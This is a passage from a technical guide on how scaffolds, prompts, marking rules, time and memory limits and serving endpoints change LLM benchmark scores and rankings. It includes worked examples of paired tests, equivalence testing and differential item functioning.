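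The argument for tuning conditions to each model is that developers train their models with particular tools and prompts, and users mostly run them that way. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, uses OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini CLI for Gemini-3.8-Flash and grok-build for Grok 4.6. The other nine models run in Anthropic's Claude Code, including some made by Anthropic's competitors. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 run at maximum reasoning effort and the rest at high, and the paper notes that these settings don't equalize computing power across providers. It presents the results as a comparison of twelve agents, each a model paired with a scaffold such as Claude Code, so they don't support a ranking of the models themselves.

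An evaluator can also spend a month tuning the setup for one model and an afternoon on another, and the scores will then partly measure that difference in effort. If the evaluator keeps whatever changes raise the benchmark score, the setup may not help on other tasks. Epoch AI warns about this and recommends choosing the setup by purpose. A standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, while finding out how far the best systems can go requires leading products such as Claude Code.

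In practice, developers often mix the two approaches. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with its rivals on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Sage and three other models, including Claude Opus 5, ran in Claude Code, and the rest ran in a different scaffold, OpenHands. The report also includes published scores from other organizations' tests, run under their original settings, but it leaves its three leading reference columns out of the ranking.

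### Prompts and marking rules

The wording of the prompt may hardly affect a capable model's score on a simple test. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied by as much across repeated runs with a single setup. The experiment could have missed a real effect of a few points, and it covered only one model, so it can't show whether changing the prompt would help one model more than another.

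The prompt can matter far more when it doesn't match how the scoring program reads answers. Verma ran Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways.

| Prompt | How the program gets the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Finds the letter in the model's written answer | 77.2 |
| Chat template, five examples | Finds the letter in the model's written answer | 75.2 |
| Plain text, five examples | Compares the probabilities of the options | 75.8 |
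| Chat template | Compares the probabilities of the letters at the first position | 21.1 |

The first three scores are within 2 points of each other. The last is 56 points below the best and lower than the 25% that guessing would score. The program read the letter's probability from the first scored position, but the chat template did not reliably put it there, so the score was low even though the model could answer the questions.

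The same mismatch produced a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. The test plan called for 500 questions, so 1.6 points would be 8 answers and could easily be chance. Verma does not identify why the gaps differ, but suggests that the models' templates may put the answer in different places or their tokenizers may treat the letters differently.

Here too, a shared condition changes the models' scores by different amounts. Suppose each model would score 75% with a method that suits it, and all three gaps are losses. With the mismatched method, Qwen would score 19%, Llama 62% and Mistral 73%. An evaluator would probably suspect an error in Qwen's score because it is below chance, but Llama's 62% would look like an ordinary result for a slightly weaker model.

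Other choices that are rarely reported with a score can also have large effects on it. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. In another test, three programs for extracting the final number were run on the same saved answers to school math problems, and the scores were 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The lowest score came from a loose rule that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

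### When one setting breaks one model

*Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) showed that minor implementation choices can change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) looked for such choices by running ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. Many of the worst faults came from settings that were the same for every model but broke only one or a few of them.

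RedSage-Bench stops a model as soon as it starts a new line. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it was cut off before it answered. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the marking program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

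The rule for scoring unreadable answers can also inflate a model's score. One task in CTI-Bench leaves them out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100% after giving only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. If the other 998 had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of its ability, since it scored 70.9% once the researchers had fixed the prompt and the marking.

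Sometimes two evaluation methods are both defensible but favor different models. RedSage-Bench, for example, can be scored from the text a model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to the answer choices.

| Marking method | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter extracted from written text | 45.7 | 85.9 | Qwen3.6 by 40.2 |
| Probabilities of the answer choices | 86.6 | 59.2 | Gemma-4 by 27.4 |

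Switching from the first method to the second raises Gemma's score by 40.9 points and lowers Qwen's by 26.7. The models, questions and correct answers stay the same, and each row uses the same method for both models. Berriche and colleagues say that neither method is better in general. If an evaluator had to use one method for both models, that choice would determine which model scored higher.

The researchers then reran the benchmarks with one standard procedure. It lets each model write until it finishes, removes the reasoning, and has a judge model read the answer for its meaning rather than its format. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the computer security part of MMLU, the four models specialized in cybersecurity each fell three to seven places. That part has only 100 questions, but every move of three or more places, on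 any benchmark, kept its direction in at least 97.7% of random resamples.

The standard procedure still applies the same rule to all models, but the rule is that every model gets to finish its answer, instead of a fixed number of tokens or a particular stop marker. This avoids most of the faults above without tuning anything to a particular model. It still requires some judgment because the judge model makes errors, and the researchers describe their procedure as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct one.

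### How much does the scaffold matter?

Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

The difference can also be small. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on another model, states that the model solved 74.2% of the same problems in the scaffold SWE-Agent and 72.0% in Claude Code. Chance could explain this difference of 11 problems, although the Claude Code run also had an extended time limit.

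*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons why a scaffold can suit one model better than another. GPT models tend to edit files with a patch in a particular format. Grok-4.20 did badly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools. Line numbers in a file help most models, but Grok had trouble telling them apart from the text. Models can also respond differently to the same instruction. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged them to check their ideas instead of reasoning at length, but Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number.

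Researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs tried a compromise between identical and tuned conditions. Every model ran in the same scaffold, with the same loop, feedback after each action and scoring, but with small adjustments for each model family, such as GPT's patch format. They compared their results with the developers' published scores for 66 combinations of model and benchmark. The published score was within the 95% confidence interval of theirs in 44 cases, lower in 17 and higher in five. Four of those five were on SWE-bench Pro, where the test files let some models look up the project's later history, inflating those models' scores by as much as 6.9%.

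A common scaffold with a few adjustments can therefore do about as well as the setups developers choose for themselves. It is a good default for comparing models, provided the evaluator uses other tasks to choose the adjustments before running the benchmark. Otherwise the adjustments become another way of tuning to the test.

### Does the order of the models depend on the scaffold?

A scaffold that raises every model's score equally would not change their ranking. To find out how often this holds, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed nine agent benchmarks on a public leaderboard and split the variation in results among models, tasks and scaffolds. They define inter-scaffold reliability as how closely two scaffolds agree in ranking models on the same tasks. A value of 1 means the scaffolds agree completely, and a value near 0 means the ranking under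 one is almost no help in predicting the ranking under the other.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published computational results. They are rough because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. The 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals still don't overlap, so a ranking from a single scaffold deserves much more trust on some benchmarks than on others.

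The same leaderboard is much better at ranking combinations of model and scaffold than at ranking models alone. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, Hardy and colleagues estimate 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations and 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A company that will use a model in the tested scaffold can rely on the ranking, but a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general often can't. Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, Online-Mind2Web's reliability for ranking models would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because its main weakness is that it has too few scaffolds.

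*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on tau-bench, the customer-service test, which comes with four scaffolds. Switching scaffolds moved a single model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the ranking of the models.

They also describe how the original scaffold for their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, made models look equal when they were not. The benchmark asks an agent to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove the duplicates and submit a clean list. The scaffold did all the hard parts, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The marking was also faulty because it checked the format of the list but not whether the records were right.

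The researchers then left these decisions to the model and marked the lists against the correct records. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0. The zeros probably exaggerate the difference, because the new setup also made the models write out the whole cleaned list, which weak models may fail to do even if they made the right decisions. But the shared scaffold had clearly hidden large differences among the models, and revealing them properly required changing both the scaffold and the marking.

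### Answer format in safety tests

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, though people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the average score was 19.6 points higher on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 4.8 higher on BBQ, which tests social bias. It was 9.2 points lower on MMLU, which was included for comparison.

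The change was not the same for every model. The table shows the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | With options | Without options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model in the first column and Opus 4.6 in the second, each by 15 points. Each percentage comes from 140 answers to 70 questions, so the exact margins are uncertain.

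The scoring method changed along with the format. A program marked the multiple-choice answers by extracting the letter, while a judge model marked the written ones, so some of the difference in results may come from a lenient or strict judge. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole procedure and does not claim that the models become safer when the answer options are removed.

### One scaffold, opposite shifts

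The main part of Gringras's study ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The benchmark not mentioned above tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another added a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, map-reduce, had the model split the question into smaller ones, answer them in separate calls and combine the results.

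On average, the first two scaffolds each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The table shows each model's average over the four benchmarks, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which has no sycophancy results.

| Model | Direct | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
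| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Llama 4 ranks last of the five models when tested directly but second with map-reduce, mainly because the other models' scores fell so much. The critic changes scores little on average, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. This turned GPT-5.2's 6.4-point lead over Llama 4 into a 1.3-point deficit, which is too small to show that Llama 4 is safer. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't show that a scaffold can be ignored when comparing two particular models.

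The largest disagreement was on sycophancy. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower than it did directly and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, on the same questions. In the gap formula from earlier, with Opus as A and Llama as B, the difference between the shifts is

−16.8 − 18.8 = −35.6

The scaffold moved the gap between the two models by 35.6 points in Llama's favor, even though both used it. For comparison, the best and worst models on this benchmark were 38 points apart when tested directly. Averaged over all the models, map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

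Part of map-reduce's effect on the other benchmarks comes from the answer format. The calls that answered the smaller questions almost never included the original options, so the models treated multiple-choice questions as open-ended. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe or correct answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about two-thirds of DeepSeek's loss, about 40% of GPT-5.2's, and none of the 15 answers Llama 4 had lost.

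Missing options probably do not explain why Opus 4.6 did worse on sycophancy with map-reduce, since it did much better without options in the format test. Gringras did not test the sycophancy questions with the options restored, so the cause is unknown.

The critic also lowered average accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the passage doesn't give enough information and the right answer is "can't tell", accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A critic that looks for bias may be pushing models to answer "can't tell" even when the passage gives the answer. A score based only on questions without enough information would have shown a small gain in safety but not the large loss in reading ability.

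One weakness of the study is that Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, helped write the software that ran it. Excluding Opus, the average loss with map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3. The study covered only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so it doesn't show whether tests for deception or dangerous knowledge are as sensitive to format.

### Time and memory

Agent benchmarks run on real machines, so a model can fail because the machine was too small or the time limit too short. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks with limits on time, memory and processors. In version 2.0, the task writers set these limits from their own experience. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. The limits or the machine's configuration were a cause in about eight of these. Some limits were so tight that even the reference solution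 could fail.

Their repaired version, 2.1, gives each of these tasks at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the marking program need. If a reference solution needs 4 GB of memory, the limit becomes at least 6 GB. This stops correct solutions from failing for lack of resources, but it doesn't guarantee that a slower agent, which may try several approaches, will have time to finish.

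In the repaired version, more than half of all failed attempts still ended because the agent ran out of time, with the share ranging from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues then raised the time limits for some of the models to 32 times the original. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. With the longer limits, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, but an evaluator who used only the standard limits could have concluded that it made the models better at solving the tasks.

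Extra resources prevent failures unrelated to ability, up to what a correct solution needs plus a margin. Beyond that, they make the test easier for slower models and scaffolds by letting them solve tasks they would otherwise have left unfinished. Eventually more time stops helping. In the 32-fold test, few attempts still ran out of time, except among the small Qwen 3.5 models, and the remaining tasks stayed unsolved.

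Whether that second effect is unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Slowness matters to a company that pays for an agent by the hour, but not to a researcher asking what a model can solve. In either case, both models need to run under the same kind of limit, and published scores often don't meet this condition. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%. Most developers report scores with the limits in place, but the developer of the Qwen models reports scores without them. If a Qwen model scored 60 without limits and a rival scored 57 with them, the rival might well score higher than the Qwen model once its limits were removed.

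Other developers change the limits differently. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* reports multiplying the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 12, up to a maximum of 12 hours, with 8 GiB of memory per task. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a six-hour limit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 GB. All of these results appear as Terminal-Bench scores, and a reader has to search an appendix to find the differences.

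For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team set the benchmark's resource limits using a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than it expected the agents to need, then tried to pick limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to change the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never reach it.

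Even the same eight-hour limit doesn't affect all models equally. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its limit on output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that raises Sonnet's output limit to 128,000 tokens. They say it might have helped, so Sonnet's score may be lower than it would be with that setting.

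The Terminal-Bench team also changed how it numbers versions. A change to the tasks, the tools or the agent's resources now produces a new major version, and evaluators have to run every model again. If only the marking changes, they only have to mark the saved results again. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 therefore come from different tests, even for the same model in the same scaffold.

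## How do you test whether a comparison survives a change of serving conditions?

The same serving condition can affect models differently, so the evaluator has to measure its effect on each one. An evaluator who can run both models under both conditions can do this in six steps.

1. Decide exactly what to claim, including whether the claim concerns the released weights or a particular service.
2. Set an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter for that claim.
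3. Run the same questions under both conditions.
4. Add a control, a change that should make no difference, to see how much the results vary on their own.
5. Estimate each model's shift and its uncertainty.
6. Test whether the shifts differ between the models.

### Setting the margin

Suppose the claim is that model A is better than model B, and A leads by 6 points on the reference deployments. If each model's score shifts by less than 2 points on the endpoints, then by the gap formula A's lead changes by less than 4 points, so A stays ahead. A margin of 2 points is therefore small enough to support this claim, but not a claim based on a 3-point lead.

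Published margins vary. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) and *Steering Under Compression* (2026), both studies of quantized models, allow 3 points. Kaya allowed 5 points for changes in safety behavior. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 points between the languages, the same tolerance it uses for its difficulty levels. That would be far too wide for comparing models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

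A margin in percentage points can also mislead near the ends of the scale. A drop in refusal rate from 99% to 97% is only 2 points, but it triples the number of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Choosing a margin of 3 points after seeing a shift of 2.8 does not test whether the comparison survives.

### Running the same questions twice

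Suppose an evaluator runs model A on 1,000 questions, once on a reference deployment and once on a provider's endpoint.

| | Right on the endpoint | Wrong on the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the reference | 645 | 60 |
| Wrong on the reference | 45 | 250 |

The score falls from 70.5% to 69.0%, a shift of −1.5 points. The 895 questions with the same result in both places cancel out, so the shift depends only on the other 105. If b questions are right only on the reference, c are right only on the endpoint, and n is the total, then

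shift = (c − b) / n = (45 − 60) / 1,000 = −1.5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √104.8 / 1,000 = 1.02 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −3.5 to +0.5. It includes zero, so the endpoint may be no worse than the reference.

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If the endpoint made no difference, each of the 105 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (60 − 45)² / 105 = 2.14, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. An exact version, which uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation, gives about 0.17. Both are well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

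An evaluator who had only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be

√(0.705 × 0.295 / 1,000 + 0.690 × 0.310 / 1,000) = 2.05 points

Without pairing, the margin of error here is twice as large, and halving it would take four times as many questions. Pairing therefore helps a lot, but it requires each model's result on every question, which most published scores don't include.

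### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

The evaluator in this example found no difference, but this does not show that the endpoint matches the reference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed models that developers call "near-lossless". With few enough questions, no test would find a difference between any two models.

The standard way to show equivalence is to run two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 points, one test must rule out a true shift of −2 or worse, and the other must rule out a true shift of +2 or better, each at the 5% level.

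| To rule out | Distance from the observed shift | In standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift of −2 or lower | 0.5 points | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| A shift of +2 or higher | 3.5 points | 3.42 | 0.0003 |

The endpoint is very unlikely to be 2 points better than the reference but could easily be 2 points worse, so the result is inconclusive.

You can check the 90% confidence interval instead of running the two tests, because both tests succeed exactly when the interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Here the interval runs from −3.2 to +0.2, which extends below the margin's lower limit of −2, so the tests do not both succeed.

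*Steering Under Compression* accounts for this in its decision rule, which allows three verdicts: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. Kaya's supplied-opening test, which uses a 5-point margin, shows how often results can be inconclusive. The table gives the change in the share of harmful replies from 16 to 4 bits, first using a judge model's labels and then using human labels, which covered fewer replies.

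| Model and labels | Shift | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, judge | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | Equivalent |
| Llama-3.2-3B, human | +0.7 | −9.1 to +10.7 | Inconclusive |
| Qwen3-4B, judge | −1.6 | −3.6 to +0.4 | Equivalent |
| Qwen3-4B, human | −4.0 | −10.8 to +0.3 | Inconclusive |

Llama's two estimates are less than a point apart, but only the first is precise enough to support a claim.

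A difference between two conditions can also be statistically significant but small enough for them to count as equivalent. In *NOLLI*, McNemar tests found a significant difference between the English and Korean puzzles for four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1. All four differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point equivalence margin.

The number of questions needed to show equivalence depends on churn. If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about

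n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × churn / margin²

With 10.5% churn and a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 2,250 questions. A half-point margin would require 36,000, so no ordinary benchmark can show that an endpoint preserves a half-point lead. The formula also assumes that the endpoint does not change the model's accuracy. If the endpoint is 1.5 points worse, showing that it is less than 2 points worse would take about 26,000 questions.

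An evaluator who cares only about losses can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* did this for llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format on 542 programming tasks, where the 3-point margin is about 16 tasks. After correction for testing several models, the p-value was under 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model, which passed, and 0.051 for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion ones, which narrowly missed.

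### When a score falls inside the interval

Some evaluators use an easier criterion and accept a build if its score lies inside the reference's confidence interval. Jia compared precisions with a stricter version, which required each build's interval to contain the other's estimate, and the 4-bit build passed.

But the 4-bit build's interval ran from 6.6 to 28.0 points, so its true effect could have been as little as a third of the FP8 reference's 19.3 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 90% interval for the difference between the builds is roughly −14 to +10 points. An equivalence test would pass only with a margin of about 14 points, which is nearly as large as the effect.

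Noise makes this criterion easier to pass, as it does with the "within range" label on the Endpoint Accuracy Index. Halving the number of questions widens both intervals, so a build that failed before may pass. An equivalence test becomes harder to pass as the interval widens.

### Adding a control

Some results will change between two runs even if the serving condition has no effect. The simplest way to measure how many is to run the reference deployment again as a control. If the rerun changes 80 of the 1,000 results in the worked example, most of the 105 changes between the reference and the endpoint are probably ordinary instability. If it changes only two, the endpoint caused nearly all of the 105, even if the gains and losses mostly cancel out.

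A rerun on a private machine may not show whether a comparison would survive a change of serving conditions. Kaya regenerated 100 replies with the same 16-bit weights for two models, and every reply was identical. This showed that the software added no noise, but not how easily a tiny disturbance could change the safety labels. The 8-bit copies described earlier were used to test that.

An 8-bit build is a fair control only if it barely changes the model's behavior. The evaluator should check this first, as Kaya did, because using 8 bits does not guarantee it. FP8 caches, for example, removed many of one model's refusals. Another possible control is to send the same requests in a different order, which *Exact on Paper* (2026) uses as the baseline for measuring the effects of serving shortcuts.

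Safety tests also need a control that doesn't measure safety, such as the capability questions in Kadadekar's batching study. If the answers to those questions change as often as the refusals do, the serving condition has no special effect on safety.

### Repeated runs and new tasks

Agents vary more from run to run than models that answer a single question. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that a coding agent using GPT-4 scored between 17.33% and 18.67% across six runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench, and describes this variance as relatively low.

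Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models in two scaffolds, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

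In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it looked through the whole directory and solved the task. Scores on a single task can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one agent on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

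Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one.

Those numbers apply to the same 500 tasks. More runs on those tasks can't fully show whether one agent would also do better on others of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the score on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and the score on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy.

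DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in the scaffold R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run on 500 newly drawn tasks would have a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. This includes the variation between runs, so the choice of tasks contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Averaging over more runs reduces only the error from variation between runs.

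| Runs per task | Standard error for the same 500 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Ten runs of 500 tasks are therefore not equivalent to 5,000 tasks. In a paired test with repeated runs, the evaluator should first average each task's results under each condition, then subtract one average from the other and calculate the standard error from the 500 differences.

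*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks graded by a language model, points out that running each question only once cannot separate random variation from a real tendency of one system to do well on a particular question with a particular judge. Its own design uses three runs.

### Do the two models shift alike?

In the worked example, suppose model B answers the same 1,000 questions, with 50 right only on the reference and 52 right only on the endpoint. Its shift is +0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.01. A's shift minus B's is −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(1.02² + 1.01²), or 1.44 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to +1.1.

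The evaluator still can't tell whether the endpoint distorts the gap between the models. The difference between the two models' shifts is about 1.4 times as noisy as either shift, so showing that it is within 2 points of zero takes about twice as many questions, or roughly 4,500. Calculating A's change minus B's change on each question can sometimes reduce that number, because the two models may fail on the same questions.

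Checking whether each model's shift is statistically significant on its own can't replace this test, because nearly identical shifts can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. With a standard error of 1.02 points, for example, a shift of −2.1 points is significant and a shift of −1.9 is not.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that a change in temperature clearly affected two models unequally. In their own scaffold, nano-agent, changing from the recommended temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's score barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.8%, so the gap between the models grew from 32.1 points to 43.4. With ten runs in each condition, the standard error of that 11.3-point change is less than 1 point for these tasks.

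Pooling several models' shifts into one average can hide differences between them. Across the three models in Kaya's supplied-opening test, 138 labels changed toward harm and 112 changed away from it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.11), but Qwen2.5-3B alone had a clear shift of 6.2 points. *Steering Under Compression* treats a pooled result as a test of equivalence only if the models' shifts are similar enough. One condition is that no more than half of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between models. Each model's own result in that study was inconclusive. The pooled interval for the 8-bit builds fell within the equivalence margin, but the paper labels this finding as descriptive.

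### Which questions behave differently?

If enough models have taken the test under both conditions, testing for differential item functioning (DIF) can show which questions caused an average shift. The analyst fits the logistic curves described earlier separately for each condition, which gives two difficulty estimates for every question.

The two sets of estimates are on different scales because each fit sets its own zero point. The analyst links them using anchor items, which are questions assumed not to have changed. If the anchors are on average 0.3 harder under the new condition, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from every difficulty in that condition. A question that went from 0.4 to 1.5 then has a corrected shift of 0.8, and the analyst flags the question if that shift is larger than chance would explain.

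Dhar and colleagues used this method in their November 2026 study of translated benchmarks, with English as the reference condition. They used the steadiest quarter of questions as anchors, tested the rest, and limited the expected share of false flags to 5%.

| | Mathematics problems (MGSM) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of questions flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
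| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest share on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, so translation did much more than make the whole test harder by a constant amount.

A classical DIF test compares test-takers of equal ability. In the same study, Dhar and colleagues consider equal ability ill-defined in their data because language affects the models' overall performance, a warning for anyone applying the method to serving conditions. Their anchors avoid the need to assume equal ability.

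How to interpret a flagged question depends on whether the change in serving conditions affects the test or the model. A looser token limit or a repaired marking program doesn't change the model's ability, so a flagged question is evidence of a fault in the test. A 4-bit build of the model may be weaker, and if it has lost mainly arithmetic ability, the arithmetic questions will be flagged. Those flags show where the build got worse, and removing the questions would hide the loss.

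Matching models by their total scores doesn't solve this either. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examined 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Two versions of Mistral 7B have nearly equal totals on a task about humorous names, but which one scores higher depends on whether the correct answer is A or C.

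A DIF analysis also requires many models. Dhar and colleagues used 102 for one benchmark and 103 for the other, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used 102 to fit similar curves for choosing test questions. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a question's difficulty is 2/√M for M models in the best case, where every model has an even chance of answering correctly. With 100 models in each condition, the difficulty has to shift by about 0.55 to be detectable, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 37%. With 10 models, it has to shift by about 1.75, enough to lower that chance to 15%. Testing hundreds of questions raises these thresholds further.

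Differential item functioning (DIF) testing suits benchmark designers, who can collect results from a hundred models. An evaluator with two models will learn more by reading the answers that changed.

### Would the ranking hold under other conditions?

A paired test covers only the two conditions that the evaluator ran. Generalizability theory addresses the broader question of how well a ranking would hold across all the conditions the evaluator considers acceptable. It treats each score as a sum of parts and estimates how much each part varies:

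score = average + model + condition + question + model × condition + model × question + condition × question + remainder

If a condition makes the test equally harder for every model, that effect belongs to the "condition" part, and it changes the scores but not the ranking. The "model × condition" part covers effects that differ between models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory therefore has two measures of error. One counts only what can change the ranking, and the other also counts what moves all the scores together.

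If V stands for the variance of each part, and the evaluator averages over n_c conditions and n_q questions, the reliability of the ranking is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×condition / n_c + V_model×question / n_q + V_remainder / (n_c × n_q))

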